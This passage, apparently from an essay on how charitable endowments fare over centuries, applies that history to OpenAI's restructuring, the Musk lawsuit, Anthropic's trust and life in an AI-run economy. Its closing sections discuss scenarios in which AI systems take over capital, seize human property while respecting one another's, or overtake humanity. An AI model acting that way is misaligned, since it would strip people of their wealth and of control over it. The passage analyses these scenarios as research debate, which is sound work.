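| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, by one report, plus all profits above the caps | About 9% to 19%, by press reports | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price soars |

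### What the attorneys general required

The attorneys general of California and Delaware each agreed, on conditions, not to object to the new structure, but neither formally approved it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out California's conditions, and Delaware's are very similar. Most of the conditions leave something open.

| Condition | What it leaves open |
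|---|---|
| The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | This lasts only while it holds its special "Class N" shares, which its board may choose to give up |
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission | Profit can still count in other decisions, such as lobbying |
| The foundation's safety committee can halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk limits | An unpublished document from September 2024 describes the committee's powers |
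| A majority of the company's directors must be independent | The company's board decides who is independent |
| The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or mission | The attorney general gets a warning, not a veto, though he could go to court |

The company must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, and its senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. If he needs experts to review a major transaction, the foundation pays their reasonable costs. This addresses the problem that defeated the Bishop Estate's masters, who had too many deals to examine.

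The two attorneys general also did more for absent beneficiaries than most supervisors in this history. They spent more than a year on the case, Jennings hired an investment bank to advise her, and they blocked a plan that would have ended nonprofit control of one of the world's most valuable companies.

They also had local interests. California and Delaware contain about half of one percent of humanity. Bonta's agreement opens with several clauses about jobs and tax revenue in California, and its first condition keeps both headquarters in the state. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists the promise to stay in California alongside the protection of charitable assets and safety. Pennsylvania's attorney general had likewise put a local community first when he stopped the sale of Hershey. Keeping OpenAI in California probably does little harm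 to the rest of the world, and it keeps the company close to an official who can supervise it, but nobody in the negotiations represented only the beneficiaries.

### Did the charity gain or lose money?

In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the foundation and the company, makes OpenAI's case. He says the nonprofit stays in control and now has large resources before AGI arrives. As the company grows, the foundation will have more to give away. The foundation's stake rose from a reported 2% to 26%, and investors who would not have accepted the old caps on returns can now fund the research.

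The nonprofit also gave up its claim to profits above the caps. OpenAI has not published enough about the caps to value that claim. As an invented example, suppose that under the old terms, the nonprofit would have received 2% of the first $1 trillion the company ever paid its owners, and everything after that.

| Total paid to owners | Nonprofit's share, old terms | Foundation's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
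| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1,020 billion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4,020 billion | $1,300 billion |

On these figures, the foundation is better off unless the company pays out more than about $1.3 trillion. OpenAI is therefore right that the change multiplied the charity's assets in most of the outcomes an ordinary investor would consider. But the founders designed the caps for the case in which AGI makes one company enormously rich, and in that case humanity's share has shrunk. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

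The foundation also holds a warrant, a right to acquire shares later, which makes up some of the difference. If the share price is more than ten times as high after fifteen years, the foundation will receive "significant additional equity". OpenAI did not say how much when it announced the deal. EconoTimes reports that the foundation's rights to shares, presumably this warrant, were worth $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, about a sixth of its holdings.

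Not For Private Gain points out that the warrant could also distort the foundation's judgment. Its safety committee may have to decide whether to delay a model, while the foundation will receive a large bonus if the company grows fast enough. A trustee of the farm would face a similar conflict if he had to decide whether a pesticide was safe, knowing that the soup kitchen would receive extra money for a record harvest.

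### Is the control real?

When the new structure began, every director of the foundation except Zico Kolter, the chair of the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. The foundation's main power is to dismiss the company's directors, so most of its board would have to decide whether to dismiss themselves. They owe loyalty to the mission at the foundation, but at the company they must also weigh shareholders' interests. The attorneys general required yearly training on the difference, which the company's own compliance officer helps provide.

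If the directors mostly favour the company, the foundation's special shares could even reduce outside supervision by removing the threat of a takeover. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights as a defence against a bid by Musk.

Other shareholders can still remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year. Critics worry that shareholders could use this power against directors they think care too much about the mission. The power looks weak for now. If every share carries one vote and the foundation uses its 26% to resist, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to vote for removal. Selling shares to pay for grants would weaken the foundation's control a little. If it sold half of them, the figure would fall to about 77%.

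The critics also complain that OpenAI has drifted from its original purpose. OpenAI created the company in 2019 to pay for the nonprofit's work on AGI. The nonprofit no longer has the right to govern AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology no longer exclude AGI. Not For Private Gain describes this as making commercial goals an end rather than a means.

The group does not think the mission is lost. The attorneys general made the company adopt OpenAI's charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. But the charter is not part of the company's certificate of incorporation, so the group doubts that the promise is legally binding.

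The old structure was also weaker in practice than on paper. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* calls the new controls weaker than the old ones but acknowledges that several scandals occurred under nonprofit control. The board that tried to dismiss Altman had more legal power than the present one and still lost. A veto over one dangerous model may be easier to use than the power to run the whole company, because staff are less likely to resign over a delay.

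Not For Private Gain listed five signs that the foundation was taking its role seriously, including a new independent director with relevant expertise. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on making AI systems do what people intend, who ran OpenAI's work on the subject until 2021. He joined the safety committee and is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment gives the foundation at least two directors who are not also directors of the company, as Delaware had required it to have within a year.

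Another sign was a chief executive independent of the company. In March 2026 the foundation was still looking for an executive director, and it had hired an OpenAI co-founder and a former OpenAI vice president to lead programmes. The group also wanted full-time staff for the safety committee and publication of the document that describes its powers, because without it outsiders cannot judge whether the committee is using them fully.

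### Musk v. Altman: who may sue for humanity?

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded a competitor, xAI. In August 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in federal court in California. Donors cannot usually enforce a charity's purpose, so he argued that his gifts of $38 million had created a charitable trust on specific terms. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that he said they required OpenAI to remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source.

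In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring, calling the existence of such a trust "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Two months later she dismissed the claims Musk had brought on the nonprofit's behalf because he had no standing to represent it, but his claims as a donor went to trial.

In January 2026 Musk, the world's richest man, asked for more than $100 billion, which the nonprofit would have paid to him personally. A lawsuit about the looting of a charity could therefore have transferred most of the charity's wealth to him. His expert had calculated the amount by multiplying the company's value by the nonprofit's share of it, then by the part of that share that the expert attributed to Musk's gifts.

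Three weeks before the trial, Musk changed his request, asking the court to give the money to the nonprofit, remove Altman from its board and reverse the October 2025 restructuring. In its reply to the court, OpenAI (2026) objected that he was again trying to sue on the nonprofit's behalf. It added that under California law only a director, a minimum number of a charity's members or the attorney general can ask a court to remove a director.

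OpenAI had an obvious interest in making this argument, but the difficulty is real, because the donor could more easily claim money for himself than for the beneficiaries.

The trial began on 27 April 2026, and the jury heard three weeks of testimony. Musk told the jurors that "it’s not OK to steal a charity", according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. Molo also presented a journal in which Brockman had written that starting a for-profit without Musk would be "morally bankrupt".

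Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control of OpenAI, stopped donating when they refused and tried to fold it into his car company, Tesla. They said he sued only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had started a rival. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) gives both sides' arguments.

The nine jurors never had to choose between these accounts. Musk had three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, so the first question was when those three years began. OpenAI pointed to 2017, when his direct donations stopped, and to 2019, when it created the for-profit. Musk said the breach was not complete, or at least not visible to him, until 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and OpenAI removed the profit caps.

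On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. The court never decided whether OpenAI had violated its charitable purpose, or even whether his gifts had created a trust.

A time limit on lawsuits is a particular problem when an endowment gradually drifts from its purpose. Each step may seem too small or ambiguous to justify a lawsuit, and by the time the overall change is obvious, the first steps are too old to challenge. Someone who sued in 2019 would have had to challenge a company that the nonprofit still fully controlled and whose profits it had capped. But without a limit, a donor could wait to see whether a charity became valuable before objecting, which is what OpenAI accused Musk of doing. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring such a case,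 but he has agreed not to object to the restructuring as long as the information OpenAI gave him was accurate.

The Decoder (2026) reports that Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and dismissed the verdict as a "calendar technicality". An appeal would be difficult, because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers said so much evidence supported the jury's finding that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot". Even a successful appeal would probably lead to another trial, not to a ruling that OpenAI had done wrong.

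### The foundation's spending and the share listing

The foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, roughly one dollar for every $4,000 it held at the end of the year. That comparison is harsh, because the foundation had received its 26% stake only two months before the year ended. In March 2026, Taylor said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation expected to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. The money is for research on Alzheimer's and other diseases, the effects of AI on jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience", which includes protection against biological threats and testing AI models for safety.

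One billion dollars is about 0.6% of the foundation's holdings. If the foundation paid out 4% to 5% a year, as American research universities do, it would spend between $6.7 billion and $8.4 billion annually. It has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and AI resilience but, according to Newsday, gave no time frame. At $1 billion a year, spending the $25 billion would take 25 years.

The foundation has good reasons to start slowly. A new organisation cannot spend billions well in its first year, and shares in a private company are hard to sell. But a foundation meant to guide the arrival of AGI has less reason than a university to save for the distant future. It also holds almost all its wealth in one company, so an accident or a failure at OpenAI could shrink the fund just when its help is most needed.

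Some grants could embarrass OpenAI, which supplies the foundation's money. Independent testing might reveal faults in the company's models, while a course that taught displaced workers to use ChatGPT would bring it customers. The foundation will have to show that it can choose grants that might embarrass OpenAI when they would do more good.

The verdict removed one obstacle to a public listing of OpenAI's shares. As of May 2026, a listing was widely expected but had not happened. It would let the foundation sell shares more easily and spread its risk, and would give outsiders a share price to watch. But the price would mainly reflect expected profits, so it could rise while the company neglected its mission. Investors who thought the directors were doing badly still could not take over the board.

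### Anthropic's trust without a fund

Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, separated control from financial interest. It is also a public benefit corporation, and in 2023 it announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees hold special shares that let them elect some of the company's directors, rising in stages from one of five to a majority of three. The trustees serve one-year terms, choose their successors and receive advance notice of certain major decisions.

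Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company and do not hold a fund for anyone, so they have no grants to steer to their friends and no warrant that rewards them for speed. They are also separate from the directors they choose, unlike most of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But the trust gives humanity no share of Anthropic's profits, and the trustees have no announced power to halt a particular model. They have to rely on the directors, who must balance the public interest against shareholders' interests.

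A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic did not specify the size of that majority in its announcement. It presented this power as a safeguard in case an experimental arrangement went wrong, but the power also lets the people whose interests the trustees are supposed to balance overrule them.

The trust is not a charity, so its beneficiaries have no attorney general to protect charitable assets for them. Lawyers who helped design it wrote in 2023 that the company could enforce the trust's terms, as could groups of shareholders who had owned enough stock for long enough. Both have financial interests that may differ from the public's.

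Christiano has served under both arrangements. As one of the Anthropic trust's first five trustees, he could help choose the company's directors. He left in 2024 to work for the US government, and now sits on a committee at OpenAI that can stop a release.

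## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The Hospital of St Cross has housed poor men, with interruptions, for almost nine centuries. OpenAI's charity is eleven years old and has only begun to make large grants. The table compares them with the other cases.

| Case | Beneficiaries | Trustee's reward | Supervisor | Main failure | What ended or corrected it | How long it served its purpose |
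|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottoman waqfs of land and buildings | Founders' families, worshippers, the poor | Often 10% to 15% of income | Local judge | Rigidity, and leases that gave property away | State takeover from 1826 | Centuries for some large ones; typical life unknown |
| Bursa's cash waqfs | Local poor, taxpayers, founders' souls | Salary, sometimes cheap loans | Local judge | Lost capital, for unknown reasons | Competition from banks; the state pooled the survivors | About a fifth lasted a century |
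| India's waqfs | Worshippers, poor Muslims | Varies | State waqf boards | Occupied land and tiny rents | Uncorrected; the 2025 Act is in court | Still running, far below potential |
| English monasteries and chantries | Dead founders, travellers, the poor | Board, lodging or pay | Patrons and overseers | Confiscation | Nothing reversed it | About four centuries for many monasteries |
| St Cross | Poor men | All surplus income | Bishop of Winchester | Capture | Court judgment of 1853 | Since about 1136, with long lapses |
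| Franklin's funds | Young tradesmen, then the public | None | City governments | Bad debts and too few borrowers | Other kinds of lending | About 95 of 200 years in Boston |
| Bishop Estate | Hawaiian children | About $900,000 a year | Probate court, attorney general | Capture | Threat to its tax exemption | Since 1887, poorly in the 1990s |
| Indian trust accounts | Native American landowners | Ordinary salaries | Congress and the courts | Lost records | Settlement of 2009 | Nobody can tell |
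| University endowments | Present and future students and scholars | Prestige; fees for outside managers | Mostly their own boards | Saving too much | Largely uncorrected | Almost four centuries at Harvard |
| OpenAI's charity | All of humanity | For most directors, a seat at the company too | Two attorneys general | Possible drift | Conditions agreed in 2025 | Since 2015 |

Pay alone does not predict how trustees behave. Franklin's unpaid managers and the Bishop Estate's highly paid trustees in Hawaii both neglected their beneficiaries, apprentices in the first case and pupils in the second. Outsiders also did more than the appointed supervisors to correct mismanagement. A retired clergyman exposed St Cross, a Blackfeet banker sued over the Indian accounts, and the Bishop Estate's whole board left only after the federal tax authority stepped in.

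### From survival to yearly rates

The funds began at different times, so yearly rates are easier to compare than lifespans. If a share *s* of funds survives for *n* years, and the risk is the same every year, then:

yearly failure rate = 1 − *s*^(1/*n*)

About a fifth of the cash waqfs that Cizakca traced in Bursa lasted a century. Putting 0.2 and 100 into the formula gives a failure rate of 1.6% a year.

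A fund that survives can still lose money through theft, fees or bad investments. If it would otherwise keep its real value, the average share of the founder's gift still serving its purpose after *t* years is (1 − failure)^*t* × (1 − leakage)^*t*, where failure is the yearly chance that the fund fails and leakage is the share a surviving fund loses each year.

| Failure each year | Leakage each year | Still at work after 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years |
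|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | None | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 47% | 22% | 5% |
| 1.6% | None | 45% | 20% | 4% |
| 1.6% | 1% | 27% | 7% | 0.5% |

If a thousand founders each endowed a 1,000-acre farm like the invented one, the rates in the bottom row would leave 200 farms of 366 acres each after a century. Together, those farms would hold about 73,000 of the original million acres.

Failure and leakage don't necessarily make endowing a bad choice, because the farms feed the poor until they fail. Over its whole life, each farm would supply on average 39 years' worth of its original bread budget, while a founder who sold the farm and spent the $10 million at once would buy 25 years' worth. If a loaf in a hundred years is worth as much as one today, the endowment does better as long as failure and leakage together stay below about 4% a year, the rate at which the farm pays out.

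The assumption of constant risk matters most over long periods. If a third of funds had a 0.5% chance of failing each year and the rest had a 5% chance, about a fifth would last a century, as in Bursa. But 12% would last two centuries, compared with 4% if every fund faced the same risk, because most of the funds left after the first century would be the lower-risk ones.

Leakage is harder to measure than failure. In *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead*, Galle found from the tax returns of American private foundations that administrative costs, relative to grants, rise by about 12% once the last living donor dies. This suggests that donors restrain their managers, but the added cost is small. If a foundation gives away 4.5% of its assets a year and spends a tenth as much on administration, the increase costs it about 0.05% of its assets a year. Some of that may pay for work the donor used to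 do for free. Ennis found that university endowments trailed index funds by 1.6 percentage points a year, which would be a far larger loss.

### What writers on long-term giving assume

Some philanthropists have considered investing money for centuries before giving it away, so they need to know how often such funds fail. In a podcast interview about patient giving (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), the economist Philip Trammell put the combined rate of confiscation and drift from the founder's values at 0.5% a year.

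Trammell took a "cursory look" at institutions of the past thousand years, mostly the past few hundred, that were meant to last and had fairly clear values. He thought they typically kept to those values for around 200 years, but called the figure "very tentative". Other writers on long-term giving have since borrowed it, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

He left out family trusts, which he said had done badly, because a large modern foundation would not resemble one. That makes sense for his purpose, but it would exclude most of Istanbul's ordinary waqfs, which provided for the founder's family. Drift is also hard to recognize. Trammell's example is ScotsCare, a charity set up about four centuries ago for poor Scots in London. Its founder may have cared about Scots in particular, or he may have wanted to help the poor people around him, many of whom were Scottish. If the charity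 began helping all poor Londoners, that would be drift only if he had cared about Scots in particular.

The history of whole countries gives a much lower estimate. Of 23 major countries that the finance scholars Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton followed from 1900 to 2018, only Russia and China expropriated investors generally, a rate of about 0.07% a year. But this estimate leaves out seizures aimed at one kind of owner, such as Henry VIII's seizure of every monastery in England. Most of the endowments in this history lost their property in this way.

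*Investing to give* (2020), a report by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, gives the least weight to the risk of losing the money or the values behind it. The report compares giving away $1 million now with investing it for ten years first. Its model multiplies the financial return by the chance that the money and values persist, and by the change in how much good a dollar can do. On average, waiting did nine times as much good, mostly because donors might learn of much better uses for the money, while the risk of losing the money or the values mattered least.

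This is unsurprising over ten years, since 85% of funds would survive that long even at Bursa's failure rate. But Founders Pledge was planning a fund that might hold its money for 500 years. At Trammell's rate, 8% of such funds would survive that long, and at Bursa's, about 0.03% would.

Founders Pledge argued that good design could remove most of the danger, for example by legally obliging the fund to give its money to charities. Such a rule would stop a trustee from spending the money on himself, but it would not have settled the Robertsons' dispute with Princeton, because Princeton was already a charity. According to *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*, the organisation later launched its fund with $1 million, under a committee of experts on the timing of gifts. The fund is far too young to test any of these rates.

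Another weakness of estimates based on history is that endowments often fail together. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, imagines a region where each year there is a 0.5% chance of a conquest that seizes every waqf. Any one waqf then has a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years. If a billion waqfs existed and none survived, it would be wrong to conclude that the chance was below one in a billion, because one conquest could have seized them all.

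A fund lost in a general seizure is still lost, as critics point out, but England's 825 monasteries all closed within about five years, so they count as little more than one case when estimating how often governments carry out such seizures. A founder therefore gets much better protection from seizure by placing ten funds in different countries than by placing all ten in one.

### Why old foundations mislead

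Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that lasted. Suppose 10,000 founders had endowed identical farms in 1521, all with honest trustees, and 1.6% of the remaining farms failed each year. About three would still be operating today by luck alone. A visitor who studied only those three might wrongly conclude that their trustees' honesty had saved them.

Istanbul has the same problem. The waqf buildings visitors see are mostly the great mosques and schools of the ruling families, but the typical founder in Adıgüzel and Kuran's sample endowed something much smaller, often a house, and mainly for private benefit.

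Old deeds mislead in a different way, since a deed can outlast the fund it created. It records what the founder promised but doesn't show whether the poor of Medina ever received any money.

Survivorship bias can also inflate estimates of investment returns. The American stock market has returned over 7% a year for a century, but investors in Russia lost everything in 1917. Trammell accepts this objection and uses lower returns in his own examples.

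The remedy is to count every fund, including those that closed. Rost, Inauen and colleagues did this in *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys* (2008) for all the Benedictine abbeys they could find in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland. They left out the years before 1000 and counted a refounded abbey as new, which gave them 150 foundations with an average life of 463 years.

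| What happened to the abbey | Share |
|---|---|
| Outside forces closed it, mainly the Reformation and later state seizures | 53% |
| It failed through mismanagement, loss of control or conversion to a church whose members could own property | 26% |
| It still exists | 17% |
| It closed voluntarily | 4% |

Dividing the number of closures by the total years the abbeys existed gives a failure rate of about 0.18% a year, roughly a ninth of Bursa's. Rost and colleagues credit the abbeys' internal rules. A monk usually belonged to one house for life, so he had a reason to care how the abbot ran it, and he had some say in how it was run. Unlike most absent beneficiaries, he could also see for himself what the abbey provided.

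The abbeys' impressive record probably overstates how well they were managed. An abbey that the state seized in 1803, for example, could not go bankrupt later. Rost and colleagues also acknowledge that excessive wealth or a poor reputation may have prompted some of the seizures. An abbey could also stay open while drifting from its original purpose. Trammell describes medieval orders that took vows of poverty and had palaces two centuries later. Reformers broke away to live more simply, but the original gifts stayed with the old order.

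### Why did some funds do better?

A supervisor may try harder if it has its own reason to inspect, but this helps the beneficiaries only if the supervisor does not also want the property's income for itself. The tax authority that forced out the Bishop Estate's board had a law to enforce and no ties to Hawaii's politicians. The Ottoman government also had a strong reason to inspect waqfs, because it was short of money, but it used its waqf ministry's control over them to keep their income.

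Founders can instead rely on a rival claimant who can sue. Trammell suggests making it easy for people to take a fund to court if it strays from its purpose. In Istanbul, relatives whom founders had cut out kept some mutawallis in check this way. But Thellusson's heirs also went to court over his fortune, and they inherited little more than he had left. Claimants who could win the money may keep suing until much of it is gone, but they have less reason to sue at all if they can only make the managers follow the deed.

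The Church of England benefited from having a lawful way to change the terms of its endowments, because it could move income from rich old bishoprics to poor new parishes. Ottoman judges also approved changes, including the double-rent leases through which waqfs lost their best property. One difference is that the mutawalli who requested such a lease could gain from it at his successors' expense. But reformers can also do harm when they have nothing to gain, as when the commissioners who reorganized England's endowed schools left poor boys without free places they had previously had.

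The last explanation is that a fund does well when the ruler needs its goodwill. Henry VIII spared the Cambridge colleges, which trained his clergy and officials, but closed the monasteries. The waqfs lost their protection once Ottoman officials had safer places to keep their wealth. The foundation in Algiers for the poor of Mecca and Medina fits this explanation less well, because it prospered with the government's backing but the government diverted part of its income.

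Political usefulness therefore seems the best predictor of which funds survived, though a poor predictor of whether the beneficiaries got the money. Ten cases are too few to separate the four explanations properly, and the explanations came from those same cases, so a fund outside the group is a fairer test.

### The Fuggerei

In 1521 Jakob Fugger, a merchant and banker, endowed a walled settlement of small houses for needy residents of Augsburg, in southern Germany. *The Princely Fuggerei in Augsburg*, published by German History in Documents and Images, gives the original terms as one gulden a year and three prayers a day for Fugger and his family. The rent is now 88 cents a year, and residents must still say the prayers. About 150 people live there, and the German broadcaster DW reports a waiting list of 80.

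According to the Library of Congress (2021), a contract with the city of Augsburg exempts the Fuggerei from tax as long as the rent stays at or below one guilder a year. If the trustees raised the rent above that limit, they would face a tax bill, and every tenant would notice. The city therefore fits the idea of a supervisor with its own reason to check on the trustees, although there is no sign that it ever had to act.

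Fixing the rent in money also happened to favour the poor, because inflation reduced the real value of what residents had to pay, whereas it would have reduced the value of a fixed dole to them. The 142 homes now bring in about €125 a year in total, and forests, other property and visitors' tickets pay for the upkeep.

Fugger Foundations' *Brief history of the Fuggerei* mentions no rival claimants, so the fund apparently did well without them. The freedom to change investments mattered much more. The endowment originally kept its money in the Fugger family's own firm, rather as some mutawallis in Bursa borrowed from the waqfs they managed. A bad year for the firm, or a king's default on his loans, could have cut off the interest. The managers later spread the money among other borrowers, and in 1660 they moved all of it into landed estates. The purpose stayed the same, and it never became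 obsolete, because Augsburg has always had people who could not afford a home.

The evidence on rulers is less clear. When Augsburg became part of Bavaria in 1806, the foundation nearly lost its independent administration, and it faced the same threat under the Nazis. The foundation credits "skilful negotiation" for keeping its independence in 1806, but does not say what Bavaria gained by agreeing. The princely family behind the foundation presumably had more to bargain with than the thirteen poor men of St Cross.

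The family still manages the foundation after five centuries, which is one counterexample to Trammell's low opinion of family trusts. The Fuggerei was also lucky. Air raids in 1944 destroyed more than half of its buildings, but almost all the residents survived in a bunker built the year before, and the foundation could afford to rebuild. It had kept its wealth in land through the German inflation of the early 1920s. If its managers had sold the forests and bought government bonds in 1914, the foundation would probably have failed, even with the same family, deed and prayers.

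## Can humans live as beneficiaries of capital that AI manages?

The residents of the Fuggerei can live cheaply because other people manage forests for them. If AI comes to do nearly all paid work, most people may have to live similarly. AI systems would run the companies, choose the investments and keep the accounts, and people would live on the returns.

People could receive income from capital by owning shares, as some do now. A government could also tax capital and pay everyone the same sum, known as a universal basic income, or give everyone a stake in the capital itself. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, favour a stake for everyone or a basic income funded by taxes on capital. They expect the share of income that goes to wages to fall towards zero once AI can do every essential task. They add that people must not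 be able to sell their stakes or accumulate other people's, or the scheme would stop reducing inequality. Each stake would then resemble a small waqf, because its holder could spend the income but not sell the corpus.

Few people could live on what they own today. According to Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the public company shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1%.

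### Who would own the wealth?

Philip Trammell, an economist who has studied patient giving, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ask who would end up rich if AI did all the work and property rights lasted, but they do not argue that those rights will last.

They argue that capital's need for workers currently limits how far saving alone can widen inequality. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulate capital, each extra machine earns them less and the workers who use it earn more. Robots that need no workers would remove this limit, and nearly all income would eventually go to whoever started rich, saved the most and took roughly the right amount of risk.

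Trusts that spend slowly would do especially well. Suppose two trusts each start with $10 million and earn 10% a year. One spends 5% a year, the minimum for American foundations, and the other spends 2%. After a century the first has $1.3 billion and the second has $22 billion. Trammell and Patel also expect founders to find better ways of binding their heirs, partly because it may be easier to commit an AI to a fixed policy than to commit a person to one.

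They would limit inequality by taxing capital and large inheritances, with countries acting together so that owners could not move their investments to a tax haven. They also mention a minimum rate of spending for the rich. Everyone else might need a maximum rate, so that they don't use up assets that they and their descendants will need forever.

These remedies require voters to keep control of the state when it no longer needs their work. Trammell and Patel think this is possible, because people can get power from their ability to destroy as well as to produce. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, endorses the reply of Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, that people's share of useful force would shrink to nothing along with their share of capital. A comment below the original essay makes the same case and adds that engineered viruses endanger people far more than they endanger machines. A state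 that feared such attacks would also have a reason to want fewer people. These objections seem right, because a threat that would mostly kill other people would not reliably protect anyone's monthly payment.

### How owners could lose their share

Mowshowitz also objects that the essay assumes people will remain the main owners of capital. He expects that if AIs are allowed to own property, they will end up with all of it because they will be better investors.

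*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, compares people in an AI economy to Europe's landowning aristocrats at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, so they were well placed to own the factories and railways too, but within one or two centuries they had become a minor force.

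He thinks they failed because the new wealth came from kinds of capital they did not understand, and much of it went to founders who started small and reinvested their profits. An investor today cannot avoid this problem by buying a little of everything, since no fund holds every start-up. Managers also know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and he expects the gap to be wider when the managers are AIs.

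Even a small yearly loss then matters, for the same reason it did when the trustee of the invented farm sold 1% of the land each year. Unlike the farm, though, an AI economy would grow. Suppose people begin with all the capital, the total grows by 10% a year, and a fixed fraction of what people own passes to AIs each year.

| Passes to AIs each year | People's share after 50 years | After 100 years | People's wealth after 100 years, before spending |
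|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 37% | About 5,000 times the original |
| 5% | 8% | 0.6% | 82 times the original |
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.003% | About a third of the original |

People's share shrinks in every row, but they become poorer only if the leak outpaces the growth. Millidge accepts this, and thinks almost everyone might live in great abundance while losing control of the economy. The first two rows are excellent for people's material needs, but worrying if people may one day need to dismiss the trustee.

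Growiec and colleagues reach a similar result. In one of their scenarios, AIs respect human property and accumulate their own alongside it, but the human share still shrinks towards zero. They point out that the effect on a country's inequality is the same whether AIs or foreigners take the gains, so research on foreign owners is relevant. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country whose foreign owners reinvest untaxed profits there and come to own about 70% of its capital. If the profits reach a quarter of all output, they own about 80%, and two taxes together reduce that 80% to the low forties. Governments could therefore slow the process considerably if they could still collect the taxes.

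Some endowments diversified beyond land, as Millidge's aristocrats did not. Much of the Church of England's wealth was once in land, and its central fund now holds a mixture of investments. But its managers had more than a century to make the change, and they could understand what they were buying.

### Would AIs have a reason to respect human property?

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, wants AIs to earn wages and own property, so that they would have something to lose if the legal system collapsed. His example is Alaska, where property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution, take it all and win any war that followed. He thinks they don't mainly because everyone else would then fear being next and stop working and investing. AIs that owned property would have the same reason not to rob people, even if people produced nothing.

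Assadi adds that AIs that earned wages could refuse to work for free, so a company could recover its costs only by training AIs that chose to pay it back. This would give companies a commercial reason to make AIs share human goals. Assadi works for a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, so he has a stake in how people answer these questions.

Daniel Filan challenged this argument in a podcast interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. He suggested that AIs could agree to take property only from those who do nothing useful, so an AI that still worked would have no reason to feel threatened. Assadi answered that every AI will one day be obsolete and living on its savings, just as people would be. He anticipated the objection that engineers could keep upgrading an AI so that it never became obsolete, and asked why they could not upgrade people too. Filan thought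 AIs would probably be easier to modify.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes a related proposal, but it assumes AIs will want to hire people. Assadi's version doesn't need that assumption, so it is more useful here.

Patel, in the first essay of a series called *Classical Liberal AGI*, compares the arrangement to pensions. An American with a six-figure salary pays roughly a fifth of it to the old, without particular affection for them, because paying is easier than emigrating or breaking the law. AIs might support people for the same reason if the tax were moderate. The comparison omits that taxpayers expect to grow old and that pensioners vote in large numbers. A commenter on the essay objects that groups have rarely, if ever, kept their political power after losing all their economic power.

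Waqfs are a good test of this argument, though none of these writers uses them. High Ottoman officials protected everyone's waqfs while their own estates were in them, much as Assadi would predict, and stopped once they could keep their wealth safely elsewhere. Likewise, AIs with property would protect people's property only while their own depended on the same laws.

The English monasteries are harder for him to explain. Henry VIII took everything from one class of owner, but other landowners did not stop investing for fear of being next, and many bought the seized land. A general attack on property, like the one in Russia after 1917, can ruin an economy, but a ruler can confine a seizure to owners who are easy to tell apart from others. People would be at least as easy to tell apart from AIs as monks were from other landowners. Mowshowitz does not discuss the monasteries, but he predicts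 that AIs would eventually take human property while respecting one another's.

Assadi lists cases in which his argument fails. A single AI that overtook everyone within days would have nobody to fear. AIs that could coordinate perfectly would not need property rights to keep the peace. He also worries about sudden contact between very unequal societies, as when British settlers in Tasmania took everything. At the start of 2026, he put the chance of an explosive burst of AI self-improvement at 5% to 10%.

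### Would the claims survive at all?

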